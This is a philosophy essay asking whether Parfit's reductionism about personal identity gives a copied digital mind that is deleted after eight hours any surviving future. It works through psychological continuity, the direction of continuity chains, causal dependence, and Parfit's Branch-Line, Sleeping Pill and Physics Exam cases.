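# Why reductionism about personal identity may not give a deleted copy any surviving future

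## The copy that will be deleted, and what reductionism says about survival

The problem of personal identity over time is what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. Reductionists answer that it involves only physical and psychological facts, such as a brain that keeps working, or memories and intentions that carry over from one day to the next. Many of them also hold that these facts, rather than identity, are what people have reason to care about when they care about surviving. Philosophers usually test both claims on imagined cases in which someone copies or divides a person, and copying poses a particular problem for the second claim.

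In a hypothetical case, a technician copies a digital mind, which is a mind that runs as software, at 9:00 on Monday. (Nobody can yet copy a human mind.) The copy works until 17:00, when the technician deletes it, and the original lives on for many years. Nobody merges the copy's memories back into the original. The two share a single past up to 9:00, and after that each has experiences the other lacks.

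Late in the afternoon, the copy reassures itself that it will live on as the original. This thought has some basis, since on Tuesday the original will have the same memories of everything before Monday, the same friends, the same character and most of the same plans. The objection is that nobody will continue from what the copy has become since 9:00. It may have changed its mind about something during a conversation, or made a resolution for the next morning, and the original knows nothing of either. One could reply that people forget whole days without much distress, but this assumes that the copy is related to the original in the same way that a person is related to their own future self who has forgotten the day. Whether it is depends on what survival consists in.

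### Reductionism and the further fact

The best-known defence of reductionism is Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit holds that a person's existence consists only of the existence of a brain and body and a series of thoughts, experiences and acts linked in certain ways. Most people already think this way about nations. France exists, but not apart from its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. A historian who knew everything those citizens did would already know what France did.

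Some non-reductionists believe that each person is a separately existing entity, such as a soul or a Cartesian Ego, a purely mental thing distinct from the brain and from any train of thoughts. Others deny that there are such entities but still hold that identity is something more than physical and psychological continuity, which Parfit calls the Further Fact View. On either view, the copy could know everything about the machines, the memories and their causes, and still not know who it is. A believer in souls might suppose that at 9:00 the soul either stayed with the original or moved to the copy, and that the copy's identity depends on which happened.

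A reductionist thinks there is nothing of this kind left to discover. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If no rule of the old club settles whether the new one is the same club, the question has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Parfit calls such questions empty, and thinks some questions about whether a future person will be oneself are empty too.

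His main argument for this is the Combined Spectrum, a range of imagined operations. At the near end, surgeons leave the patient alone. In each further case they replace a few more of the patient's cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's, so that whoever wakes up has a little more of her memory and character and a little less of the patient's. At the far end they destroy the patient and build a replica of Garbo, who is plainly somebody else. If "Will it be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in this range a few cells make the difference between life and death, and nobody could ever find out where. Parfit finds it easier to believe that the question has no answer in the middle cases. He allows that if memory and character had always survived intact up to some critical point and then suddenly vanished, that would have been evidence that an Ego had departed, but he thinks no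 such evidence exists.

Even so, the copy and the original are not one person while both are running. Parfit says that when a person and a replica exist side by side, it makes a real difference which of them will feel some future pain. So the copy cannot reassure itself simply by calling the distinction between itself and the original a matter of words.

### Connectedness, continuity and relation R

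If identity consists in more particular facts, we need to know which ones. Parfit begins with direct psychological connections. These hold between a memory and the experience remembered, and between an intention and the later act that carries it out. A belief, desire or trait that someone continues to have is also a direct connection. Psychological connectedness means that such connections hold. It comes in degrees, because a person today might have several thousand connections to a person yesterday, or only one.

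Connectedness is strong when there are enough direct connections. Parfit thinks that nobody can plausibly define what counts as enough, because connectedness is a matter of degree. He claims only that someone has enough across a given day if they keep at least half as many as almost everybody keeps from one day to the next. If nearly everyone carried at least four thousand connections from each day to the next (an invented figure), two thousand would be enough.

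Identity cannot consist in strong connectedness alone, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. But a woman of fifty may remember almost nothing of any given day when she was thirty, even if she has been strongly connected from each day to the next ever since. Psychological continuity, which is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness", is transitive, so she is continuous with her younger self through the days between, however little she remembers. Parfit regards connectedness as the more important of the two relations, both in theory and in practice.

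Cause matters as well. A climber is knocked unconscious, and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, and his impression is accurate, but it comes from the companion's story, so it is not a memory of the fall. Parfit therefore requires the right kind of cause, and he distinguishes three versions of the requirement:

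| Version | What may cause the continuity | Does the copy at 9:00 continue the earlier mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Only the normal cause, which in human beings includes the continued existence of the brain | Unclear, since nobody has settled what is normal for software |
| Wide | Any reliable cause | Yes, if the copying process is reliable |
| Widest | Any cause | Yes |

The right-hand column applies his distinction to the Monday case. He thinks the choice between the three matters little, and compares it to the question of whether someone with artificial eyes can see. If a device gave a blind person visual experiences that tracked the objects in front of her, one might refuse to call it seeing, but it would be just as good as seeing.

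Appealing to the copy's memories may be circular. If people can remember only their own experiences, then saying that the copy remembers Sunday presupposes that the copy is the person who lived through Sunday. Parfit answers with a wider notion, quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody had it, and the apparent memory causally depends on it in the right way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she then quasi-remembers a flash of lightning that Paul saw in Venice. The copy has quasi-memories of Sunday in the same sense, whether or not it is the person who lived through Sunday.

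Parfit defines relation R as psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause, and claims that relation R is what matters in survival. He also makes the separate, more contentious claim that any cause will do. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he explains "what matters" as whatever in our survival gives us a reason for special concern about our own future, including dreading a pain or looking forward to a pleasure. He imagines a man who would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a future Tuesday. That a pain will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it more. Most people think that "it will be mine" is a much better reason, and Parfit sets out to undermine this belief.

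### The non-branching condition

Relation R can hold without identity because one person can be R-related to two later people but cannot be identical to both. At 17:00 on Monday, the copy and the original are both strongly connected to the mind that existed at 8:59. They are two different minds by then, so they cannot both be identical to it. To keep identity one-to-one, Parfit adds a proviso about branching to the psychological criterion of identity. Under the resulting criterion, a person today is the same as some past person only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

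Applied strictly to Monday, the proviso has the odd result that neither the copy nor the original is the person who existed at 8:59, although nothing has happened to the original except that another program has started elsewhere. The original would be that person under a criterion based on physical continuity, provided that it alone stays on the old hardware.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to results of this sort. He argued that whether some future person is me should depend only on the relation between the two of us, never on what happens to a third party, and that something as important as identity should not depend on a trivial fact. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the book's chapter on division, Parfit agrees that both requirements are plausible and that the non-branching criterion violates both. He concludes that the importance people attach to identity belongs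 to relation R, which does not depend on third parties, and he does not look for a better criterion of identity.

### My Division

The chapter's central case, which goes back to the philosopher David Wiggins, is My Division. An accident has fatally injured Parfit's body and the brains of his two identical brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each of whom believes he is Parfit, seems to remember Parfit's life, and has his character. The case requires that either half of the brain could support a full mental life, which may be true of few people or none, and that surgeons could divide the lower brain, which Parfit expects will never be possible. He regards these obstacles as merely technical. He believes the feature that might have seemed impossible in principle, a single consciousness splitting into two streams, has already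 occurred in epileptic patients whose surgeons cut the fibres between the upper hemispheres.

Parfit builds up to the double operation from simpler cases. He would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's healthy body, much as the recipient of a new heart survives. People have also survived the loss of one hemisphere, so he would survive if surgeons transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. In the double operation, surgeons transplant both halves, each into a different body. It would be strange if this killed him: "How could a double success be a failure?" He can't be just one of the two resulting people, because nothing favours either. Saying that he is both would stretch the concept of a person a long way, since the two might live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other when they meet years later over a game of tennis. He concludes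 that the best description is that neither of them is him.

After the double operation, the man's relation to each of the two resulting people is the same one that would have counted as ordinary survival had there been only one of them. Nothing is missing from that relation, and only the duplication prevents identity. If identity were what matters, he should regard the operation as nearly as bad as death. Parfit compares this to someone who is offered a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as death. The only difference is that in division the extra years run at the same time. So what matters in survival must be present in the double case even though identity is absent.

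A defender of identity can still point out that identity has an ingredient that relation R lacks, namely uniqueness. *What Matters in Survival*, a set of course notes on the chapter, gives the relation as a formula:

PI = R + U

Here PI is personal identity and U is the fact that R holds between one person and only one future person. Perhaps U is what people rightly care about. Parfit gives U a little weight, because two people who both want to write the same book, or who love the same woman, would have problems that one person would not. But U does not change the relation to either person in itself, and he thinks that what matters most must lie in that relation. This last premise is the one to challenge, and anyone who rejects it has to say that a patient who would have welcomed the first transplant should dread it on hearing that the second has also succeeded.

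Parfit also has a shorter argument for the same conclusion, which does not need division. He argues that if identity just consists in certain other facts, only those other facts can have importance in themselves. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied that facts which are trivial on their own may matter because they make up a person's continued life. He added that, by Parfit's reasoning, nothing would matter if everything consisted in facts about particles. Parfit answered that he means a closer and partly conceptual relation, in which anyone who knows the facts about continuity and understands the word "person" can work out the facts about persons, which nobody could do from the movements of particles. This answers the objection about particles, but it will not convince someone who thinks that a continued life is valuable as a whole. My Division is the stronger argument because it describes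 a case in which identity is lost and nothing else seems to be lost with it.

In the earlier paper *Personal Identity*, Parfit points out that a person about to divide has direct control over what both successors do. At 8:55 on Monday, the mind can decide that the copy will draft a report and the original will answer letters. It need not persuade either of them. As long as each can tell which one it is, each starts work at 9:00 with the decision already made and will carry it out unless it changes its mind. Both inherit the mind's memory and character in the same way. My Division therefore gives the mind at 8:55 a reason to find the thought "I will live on as the original" consoling, even if the word "I" is not strictly correct.

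The copy, however, has the thought at 16:55, when it is already one of the two minds that resulted from the division. In My Division, Parfit compares the person before the operation with each of the people after it, and his argument depends on the relation between them being the same in the double case as in the single one. He separately defends the view that a short branch which ends is about as good as survival, but that defence is not part of My Division. So although the mind at 8:55 has what matters in both the copy and the original, it does not yet follow that the copy has what matters in the original.

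## Why continuity runs from the split to the original but not from the copy

A chain of memories and intentions runs forward from the mind before the split to the original on Tuesday. A chain from the copy at 16:55 can reach the original on Tuesday only by going back to the split at 9:00 and then forward. Parfit's main definition of psychological continuity, as overlapping chains of strong connectedness, leaves open whether a chain can go backward and then forward in time. If it can, the copy is psychologically continuous with the original.

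### Ordered and unordered continuity

In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Johan Gustafsson defines chains that may reverse direction separately from chains that may not. His definitions apply to person-stages, which are persons as they are at one time or over a brief stretch of time. We can therefore ask what continues the copy at 16:59 without first deciding which person the copy is. Below, x, y and z1 to zn are person-stages.

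- Ordered connectedness: x C y if x is strongly psychologically connected to y, with the right kind of cause, and x exists earlier than y or at the same time.
- Ordered continuity: x R y if x C y or y C x, or if there are stages in between such that x C z1, z1 C z2, …, zn C y, or such that y C z1, z1 C z2, …, zn C x.
- Unordered connectedness: x C* y if x is strongly psychologically connected to y, with the right kind of cause.
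- Unordered continuity: x R* y if x C* y, or if there are stages in between such that x C* z1, z1 C* z2, …, zn C* y.

A C-link between stages at different times always runs from the earlier stage to the later one, while a C*-link runs in both directions. R holds between a woman at thirty and the same woman at fifty, whichever stage we name first, but the chain between them must run in one direction throughout. R* drops that condition, so its chains can go back in time for some links and forward for others.

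### Monday in five stages

Let M be the mind at 9:00, just before the branches separate. K1 and K2 are the copy at 10:00 and at 16:59, and O1 and O2 are the original at 10:00 and on Tuesday. M has a C-link to each of the other four, because each keeps most of M's memories, beliefs and plans over so short a time. K1 also has a C-link to K2, and O1 has one to O2. Suppose these six are the only C-links between different stages.

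| | M | K1 | K2 | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (mind, 9:00) | – | R | R | R | R |
| K1 (copy, 10:00) | R | – | R | R* only | R* only |
| K2 (copy, 16:59) | R | R | – | R* only | R* only |
| O1 (original, 10:00) | R | R* only | R* only | – | R |
| O2 (original, Tuesday) | R | R* only | R* only | R | – |

Any two stages that stand in R also stand in R*, so "R* only" marks the pairs that stand in R* but that no one-way chain joins. K2 and O2 are one such pair. K2 R* O2 is true because K2 C* M and M C* O2 are both true. But the step from K2 to M goes back almost eight hours. M C K2 is true but K2 C M is false, so the two steps do not form a chain of C-links.

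Nothing after 17:00 stands in R to K2, the copy at 16:59. If some stage y after 17:00 did, a chain of C-links would connect them. No C-link leads to an earlier stage, so the chain would have to run from K2 to y. Since the copy has no stages after 17:00, some link would have to lead from a stage of the copy to a stage of someone else, and the original is the only candidate in the example. But none of the original's mental states comes from the copy, so no link from the copy to the original has the right kind of cause, and there is no such chain.

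This argument does not depend on the original's survival. K2 has no R-related stages after 17:00 when the original lives on, and it would have had none if the technician had deleted both minds at 17:00. The original's survival does matter for M, because O2 is the only stage in the table that continues M beyond Monday.

### Parfit and Lewis on direction

Parfit adopted the one-way requirement as early as *Personal Identity* (1971), where he imagines beings like us who reproduce by dividing. One of them, A, divides into B+1 and B+2, which later divide too. A is psychologically continuous with all its descendants, because each generation inherits memories and intentions from the one before. In a footnote, Parfit adds that the "chain of continuity must run in one direction of time", and that B+2 is therefore not continuous with B+1.

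Parfit repeats the point in *Reasons and Persons*, where the first of these beings is called Eve. Two of her descendants, Quarta and Septima, are on different branches. Both are psychologically continuous with Eve but, he says, not with each other. Continuity is transitive if we follow it in only one direction in time, but not if a single argument uses both directions. He suggests that these people could call anyone on the line leading down to them an ancestral self, and anyone on the lines leading down from them a descendant self. In these terms, M is an ancestral self of the copy at 16:59. The original on Tuesday is a descendant self of M, but neither an ancestral nor a descendant self of the copy.

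David Lewis's *Survival and Identity* (1976), the other classic statement of the psychological view, has the same requirement. Gustafsson reports that Lewis counts two stages as R-related if one is related to the other either forward or backward, and that Lewis says the resulting relation is intransitive. It could not be intransitive if a chain could change direction. Uzquiano shows this for a person who divides, in a set of notes on Lewis's paper also titled *Survival and Identity*. The stage before the division is R-related forward to two simultaneous stages after it. Each of those is R-related back to the earlier stage, but they are not R-related to each other.

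There is a good reason for this requirement. Memory leads from an experience to a later recollection, and intention leads from a decision to a later act. When every link in a chain runs in the same direction, each stage can pass something on to the next, even if nothing from the first stage remains in the last. In the chain from K2 through M to O2, however, one link consists in what the copy got from M and the other in what the original got from M. Both connections are genuine, but neither passes on anything the copy thought after 9:00.

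Clock time is only a rough guide to the order. Gustafsson points out that for someone who travels into the future and meets their older self, the relevant order is that of personal time, which is time as it passes in the traveller's own life. Something similar matters for software, because a technician can pause it. Suppose the technician had frozen the original at 9:00 and restarted it only on Tuesday morning. All its later experiences would then come after the copy's deletion. But the original would still resume from M, and K2 would still have no C-link to the original.

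Some philosophers prefer the unordered relation. Paul Grice analysed personal identity in terms of a series with that structure as early as 1941. But neither Parfit nor Lewis meant R*, so their definitions don't support the copy's claim to continue as the original. Whether R* could justify special concern is a separate question.

### Brueckner's objection

Brueckner (1993) had nevertheless read Parfit as saying that continuity is transitive without restriction. While examining Parfit's case for caring about psychological continuity rather than identity, in *Parfit on what matters in survival*, he tried to make the non-branching condition on identity precise. He proposed that X and Y are stages of the same person if and only if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no third stage Z is continuous with one of them but not with the other.

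In My Division, let A be a stage before the operation, and let B and C be stages of the two people who wake up. A and B are continuous. The case counts as branching under Parfit's condition only if a third stage is continuous with A but not with B. Brueckner objected that C does not qualify, because Parfit had defined continuity as transitive. C is continuous with A, and A is continuous with B, so C is also continuous with B. The case therefore does not count as branching, and all three count as stages of one person under the criterion, which is the result Parfit added the condition to prevent.

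Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, replied that he had only ever taken continuity to be transitive in one direction in time, and he cited both of the earlier passages. B and C are then each continuous with A but not with each other, so Brueckner's condition works as intended. Parfit said the condition might be just what he needed. He also granted that treating continuity as a relation between person-stages, as Brueckner had done, is more accurate, although he thought it made the discussion longer than necessary.

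Brueckner's reading is understandable, since the page of *Reasons and Persons* that defines continuity calls it transitive without qualification. But the criterion of identity on the next page compares someone today with someone at a past time, so it already runs in one direction, and Parfit's reply is consistent with what he had published. If chains could reverse direction to connect the copy to the original, K2 would be continuous with O2, but K1 would equally be continuous with O1. Brueckner's condition would then no longer distinguish two minds running on different machines and having different thoughts. A reductionist who wanted unrestricted transitivity would need some other way to tell them apart.

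### What the copy and the original share

The proof that nothing continues the copy relied on the premise that none of the original's mental states comes from the copy. But on Tuesday the original still has nearly all the beliefs, traits and plans that the copy had at 16:59, and Parfit counts lasting beliefs and desires as direct connections. One could therefore object that the copy's beliefs last in the original, so there is a C-link straight from K2 to O2.

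Such a link would not break the direction rule, because Tuesday comes after Monday. Gustafsson's definition also allows C-links between simultaneous stages, so similarity could connect the copy and the original at 10:00. If this proposal fails, the causal requirement must be the reason.

Gustafsson considers the same problem for My Division. Two people wake up, whom he calls Lefty and Righty, and he calls Righty in later life Old Righty. Lefty and Old Righty probably share a great many beliefs and desires. Unless the shared states must be related in some particular way, the two are strongly connected, and Lefty has reason for special concern about another person's old age. Gustafsson finds this implausible and suggests that requiring causal dependence might prevent it.

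Two things can match without either depending on the other, because they may have a common cause. Suppose two copies of a novel from the same print run contain the same misprint. Correcting it in one copy doesn't change the other, but correcting the printing plate before the run would have prevented the misprint in both.

The same test works for beliefs. Suppose the mind believes at 9:00 that a colleague is unreliable, and that both the copy at 16:59 and the original on Tuesday still believe it.

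| What happens instead | The copy at 16:59 | The original on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The mind changes its opinion at 8:59 | Thinks the colleague reliable | Thinks the colleague reliable |
| The copy changes its opinion at 14:00 | Thinks the colleague reliable | Thinks the colleague unreliable |
| The original changes its opinion at 14:00 | Thinks the colleague unreliable | Thinks the colleague reliable |
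| The technician deletes the copy at 9:01 | Does not exist | Thinks the colleague unreliable |

What the original believes on Tuesday depends on the mind at 9:00 and on the original's own Monday. It doesn't depend on the copy, and the same is true of the original's traits and plans, including those the copy shares. The two match in these ways because each inherited them from M. Lewis would not count this match as a connection between the copy and the original, since he requires "bonds of lawful causal dependence" between stages, a phrase that *Survival and the First Person Perspective* (2019) identifies as central to his account. On his view, according to NYU's *Lewis* (2001), a course handout, a person has what matters in survival if later stages contain "appropriate future successors" of that person's thoughts, desires and traits. The original's opinion of the colleague on Tuesday is a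 successor of M's opinion, and the original would have held it even if the copy had never run.

Parfit suggests giving more weight to distinctive connections, meaning those that are different in different people. Eve's remote descendants inherit her ability to speak and swim, but everyone in that community has these abilities, so they are little help in working out who descends from whom. As Gustafsson objects, relying on distinctiveness instead of causes makes the account circular, because we have to know which people are different before we can tell which states are distinctive. In the Monday case, a vivid memory of a particular childhood illness is distinctive if the copy and the original count as one person, but shared between two people if they do not.

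Another suggestion is that the copy and the original have only the same type of belief. Each has its own token, or particular instance, just as two printed copies of a sentence are two tokens of one type. If a connection requires the same token to persist, K2 and O2 are not connected. But this needs an account of what makes a token persist, and Gustafsson warns that if the answer is a continuous path through space and time, the theory is no longer fundamentally psychological. The requirement might also disconnect the copy from M. If the copy is software that started on a new machine, its beliefs may have been new tokens from the first moment. Causal dependence avoids this result because it connects M to both branches without connecting the branches to each other.

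### Whether any cause will do

Parfit defends his claim that any cause will do by comparing an unreliable cause to a treatment that usually does nothing but occasionally cures the disease completely. The patients it cures are as well off as if the treatment had been reliable, so Parfit argues that only the effect matters in those cases. By the same reasoning, it should not matter how a future person comes to have my memories and character.

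"Any cause" can mean two things. It may mean that the later state must depend on the earlier one, but by any means, including a radio signal or a file transfer. Then the copy still isn't connected to the original, because the original's beliefs on Tuesday don't depend on the copy's. Or it may mean that no dependence is necessary, so that a future person who happens to share my belief is connected to me. In that case K2 and O2 are strongly connected by similarity alone, the premise of the proof is false, and the copy has a future in the sense of relation R.

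It is not certain which of these Parfit intended. As evidence for the more permissive meaning, Gustafsson cites a 2008 remark in which Parfit calls it irrelevant how the continuity is caused. He also reports that, according to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, Parfit preferred the version without dependence when asked about the distinction. The philosopher Scott Campbell has explicitly argued for dropping the causal requirement.

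That version is hard to reconcile with what Parfit wrote about branching. Directly after A divides, B+1 and B+2 are as alike as two people can be. If likeness were enough, each would be strongly connected to the other a moment later, and the 1971 footnote would be wrong about the case it describes. Parfit also discusses a man whose replica was made from a scan that morning. He says the replica is continuous with the man as he was in the morning, not as he is now. The man can't have changed much by the afternoon, so Parfit can't mean likeness alone. His published claims about branches make sense only if later states have to come from earlier ones, whatever he said in conversation.

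Even if we accept the permissive version, it gives the copy less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy at 16:59 has four thousand memories, beliefs and traits from before the split and another hundred and fifty acquired since. The original on Tuesday still has nearly all of the four thousand, but it shares any of the hundred and fifty only by coincidence, for instance if both minds happened to read the same news. That is enough similarity for strong connectedness, but the original has no counterpart to the resolution the copy made at 15:00. A mind that an unrelated engineer built from scratch could, by luck, match the copy just as closely. Anyone who accepts similarity without dependence has to say that this mind would continue the copy as well as the original does.

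### A message to the original

The copy can influence the original by sending it a message. At 16:50 it writes that it has thought again about the colleague, now considers her reliable and has decided to offer her a job. On Tuesday the original reads the message, agrees and makes the offer. This time the original's belief depends on the copy's, and the copy's intention leads to the original's act. If any kind of dependence is enough, these are direct psychological connections, and they run forward in time from K2 to O2.

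A handful of opinions and decisions is also far too little for strong connectedness, so K2 C O2 remains false and the table does not change. Parfit's relation R is broader than Gustafsson's here, because it includes connectedness of any degree as well as continuity. Gustafsson doubts that an account of what matters should have a threshold, since what matters plausibly comes in degrees. On a view without a threshold, the message gives the copy a slight connection to Tuesday, and a longer message would give it a stronger one.

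Gustafsson gives an example that makes this hard to accept. Lefty publishes a philosophy paper that persuades Old Righty to share many of Lefty's most fundamental beliefs, so Old Righty's beliefs now depend causally on Lefty's. If such connections count, enough of them would give Lefty the same kind of concern for Old Righty's future as for his own, and an influential author would have this concern for many readers. Gustafsson concludes that a defender of continuity must require the normal cause, which involves the continued existence of a brain. He accepts that this makes it doubtful whether teletransportation or mind uploading could preserve what matters.

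This remedy doesn't help the copy. It removes the connection that the message created and, depending on what is normal for software, may also remove the copy's connection to M. It is also more drastic than necessary. Parfit points out that a person about to divide has direct control over both successors. A reductionist could build on this and count only states that pass directly from one stage to the next, without the recipient first having to read about them and be persuaded. Lefty's paper would then create no connection of the relevant kind, while a file transfer at 9:00 still would. But the reductionist could then no longer say that any cause will do, and Parfit would have to explain why this restriction on causes is less arbitrary than the one he rejects.

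The copy's message works the way the paper does. The original has to find it, believe it and decide whether to act on it, as Parfit did with a letter he once wrote to himself before a sleeping pill erased his memory of writing it. The original might judge that the copy was tired and ignore the advice. The result would be different if the technician wrote the copy's whole afternoon into the original's memory before deleting the copy. On Tuesday the original would then seem to remember the conversation that changed the copy's mind, and would already intend to make the offer. K2 C O2 would be true, and continuity would run from the copy to the original as directly as it does from the mind at 9:00.

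## Parfit's reply: a short branch that ends is about as good as survival

In Section 97 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit accepts that nobody continues the latest thoughts of someone in a position very like the copy's. He argues that this makes little difference, because someone on a short branch that is about to end still has almost everything that matters in survival.

### The Branch-Line Case

Parfit starts from teletransportation, an imagined way of travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells. It sends the record by radio to a machine on Mars, which builds a replica out of new matter. The replica seems to remember the traveller's life up to the scan, and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars, while others think he has died and the replica is someone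 else.

After several years of such trips, the traveller presses the button and stays conscious. The attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, but it has damaged the traveller's heart, and he will die within a few days. The traveller can talk to his replica over an intercom. The replica is healthy, with forty years of life ahead, and promises to take up the traveller's life where he leaves off and finish his book.

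Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The traveller is on the branch line, which ends on Earth in a few days, and the replica is on the main line. They clearly seem to be two people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Parfit argues against the natural conclusion that the traveller's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death.

### When the original is the one who dies

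In the Branch-Line Case the original dies and the replica lives on, whereas on Monday the copy is deleted and the original continues. This makes no important difference to a reductionist who, like Parfit, accepts relation R with any cause. Two people continue the man who pressed the button, just as two minds continue the mind at 9:00. Nobody continues the thoughts that the traveller or the copy had after the split.

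The reversal does matter to reductionists who think that survival requires the same brain. Under the Physical Criterion, which Parfit also counts as reductionist, a person continues to exist as long as enough of their brain remains the brain of a living person and has not branched. By this test, the traveller who is about to die is the man who pressed the button. If we treat hardware as the counterpart of the brain, the copy on Monday is a new mind that exists for eight hours, and the mind that lived through Sunday continues as the original. The philosopher Thomas Nagel would draw the same contrast, since Parfit reports him as holding that each of us is essentially a brain, whose continued existence is what fundamentally matters.

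Gustafsson's conclusion that psychological continuity must have its normal cause has a similar effect. If it is right, nobody continues even the traveller of that morning, because the replica has a new brain. On Monday the original continues the mind at 9:00 in the normal way, but the copy may not. The survivor can be a consolation to the one who dies only if both are connected to the mind before the split, and in each case the normal-cause requirement threatens one of those connections. Parfit's reply is therefore open only to reductionists who accept abnormal causes.

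### The Sleeping Pill

Parfit concedes that, as the one-way requirement implies, the replica continues the traveller only as he was that morning. He identifies two features that might make the traveller's position worse than ordinary survival. No one will continue the traveller's latest thoughts, and his life overlaps with the life of the person who will outlive him. Parfit offers an analogy for each.

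The first case comes from his own experience. Some sleeping pills cause retrograde amnesia. Someone who takes one may stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half hour. Parfit imagines himself near the end of that hour. The person who wakes in his bed tomorrow will be continuous with him as he was half an hour ago, but not with him as he is now. He is on a psychological branch line, which will end when he falls asleep.

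Suppose he has been worrying about a practical question, and during this half-hour he sees the answer and decides what to do. Normally he would still have the intention in the morning, but this time he won't, so he has to write himself a letter and leave it where he is bound to notice it, as if he were writing to someone else. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and had no memory of writing it.

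Parfit never says outright that a person in this position has nothing to dread. Speaks (2018), in the course handout *Personal identity and division*, supplies the premise that we don't find the idea of taking such a pill terrifying, although it might be a little better to remember the missing thoughts. In the same way, it would be only a little better for the traveller if his replica were conscious of what he has thought since the scan.

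Most people would probably agree with Parfit about the pill. His question also fits the copy's situation, because he asks about someone already in the half-hour they will forget, not someone deciding whether to take the pill, and the copy is already in its last day. But losing a memory may not be like being deleted, since the brain that took the pill goes on working.

According to Parfit, taking the sleeping pill is just like a version of the Branch-Line Case in which the replica doesn't exist until after the traveller has died. On Monday, the technician could produce this version by freezing the original at 9:00 and restarting it once the copy is gone. In the actual case, the original and the copy run at the same time, and nothing in the Sleeping Pill case corresponds to this overlap.

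### The Physics Exam

To address the overlap, Parfit discusses divided minds, using a simplified version of tests psychologists have given to epileptic patients with disconnected hemispheres. The patient looks at a screen whose left half is red and whose right half is blue. When asked how many colours there are, the patient writes "Only one" with both hands. When the patient is asked which colour it is, one hand writes "Red" and the other writes "Blue". Parfit concludes that the patient sees both colours, but in two separate streams of consciousness.

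He then imagines a device that lets him divide his mind by raising an eyebrow and reunite it by lowering one. With fifteen minutes left in a physics exam, he can think of two ways to tackle the last question and doesn't know which will work. He divides his mind for ten minutes and works on one calculation with each hand. In the right-handed stream he can see his left hand writing, but he has no more access to the thoughts behind it than to another candidate's thoughts. When he reunites his mind, he seems to remember doing both calculations, each without being aware of the other.

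Parfit thinks it implausible that more than one person sat this exam. If more than one did, we might have to say that he ceased to exist for ten minutes while two new people did the calculations, each wrongly believing that he was Parfit. So one person can have two streams of consciousness and be unaware, in each, of what he is thinking in the other. To tell himself something across the division, he would have to write a letter with one hand and put it in the other.

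Parfit applies this to the traveller, who can say, if it helps, that he now has one stream of consciousness on Earth and another on Mars. The intercom is then only a way for him to communicate with himself. Parfit adds that this description cannot be factually mistaken.

When Parfit discusses My Division, he says it is plausible to speak of a single person in the exam case because the divided mind is soon reunited and there is only one body. The traveller and his replica have two bodies, and their minds will never be reunited. More importantly, Parfit holds that how we choose to describe such cases has no rational significance. If so, calling the replica "my other stream" cannot give the traveller a reason for calm that he lacked when he called it someone else.

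The exam makes it hard to believe that the overlap itself is bad, and the Monday case supports Parfit here. The copy's thoughts after 9:00 end at 17:00 whether the technician runs the original all day or freezes it until the evening. An objector can grant that the overlap does no harm and still complain that the branch ends.

### Combining the two analogies

Parfit thinks that the two analogies together are enough to defend his claim. But neither of them has everything that the traveller's situation has:

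| Case | Is the survivor the same person? | Does anyone continue the latest thoughts? | Do two streams run at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Pill | Yes, as Parfit describes it | No | No |
| Physics Exam | Yes | Yes, after the reunion | Yes |
| Branch-Line Case | No | No | Yes |
| The copy on Monday | No | No | Yes |

The lost half-hour and the overlap between the two lives are each harmless alone, but they may not be harmless together. The lost half-hour may seem trivial in the pill case because nobody doubts that the person who wakes up is the person who took the pill. Once the two lives overlap, the traveller can no longer take for granted that the survivor is the same person.

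Parfit would cite My Division to show that identity is not what matters. But in that case, both people who wake up continue the patient as he was just before the operation. The traveller has neither identity nor this continuity. One could therefore agree with Parfit about the pill, because the same person wakes up, and about My Division, because somebody continues the patient's latest thoughts. One could still regard the traveller's prospect as nearly as bad as death.

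The best answer to this objection is that, for a reductionist, identity adds little to the pill case beyond the survival of the same brain. Parfit compares the wish to keep one's present brain to the wish to keep the same wedding ring when an exactly similar one is available. He says it may not be irrational to care a little about this, but it would be irrational to care a great deal. If he is right, we lose almost nothing by supposing that the brain in the pill case is not the same one, and the result is very close to the Branch-Line Case. This will not persuade anyone who finds the pill harmless precisely because the same brain wakes up.

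We can also combine the two features in one case. Suppose that nine minutes into the exam the device fails and the left-handed stream stops for good, while the right-handed stream carries on and never remembers the other calculation. Someone who agrees with Parfit will say that the candidate has lost nine minutes of arithmetic, but someone worried about the copy will say that whoever was thinking in the left-handed stream has come to an end. The combined case is a fairer comparison than either of Parfit's, but it is much less obviously harmless.

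### How short the branch must be

Parfit concludes that, on the branch line, "my relation to my Replica contains almost everything that matters". He allows that it may be slightly inconvenient to have a replica who continues the traveller as of this morning rather than this afternoon.

Parfit limits the claim to short branches. He agrees that if the replica had started to exist forty years ago and had lived his own life since, the dying man's prospect would be much worse than ordinary survival, although still better than ordinary death. The prospect would be about as good as survival if the replica were continuous with the dying man as he was ten minutes or ten seconds ago. Parfit cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that such brief overlaps cannot rationally matter much.

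Those figures are from the first printing. They would not have covered the traveller himself, who lives for a few days after the scan. In a later printing the examples are ten days and ten minutes, so the copy's eight hours now fall between them.

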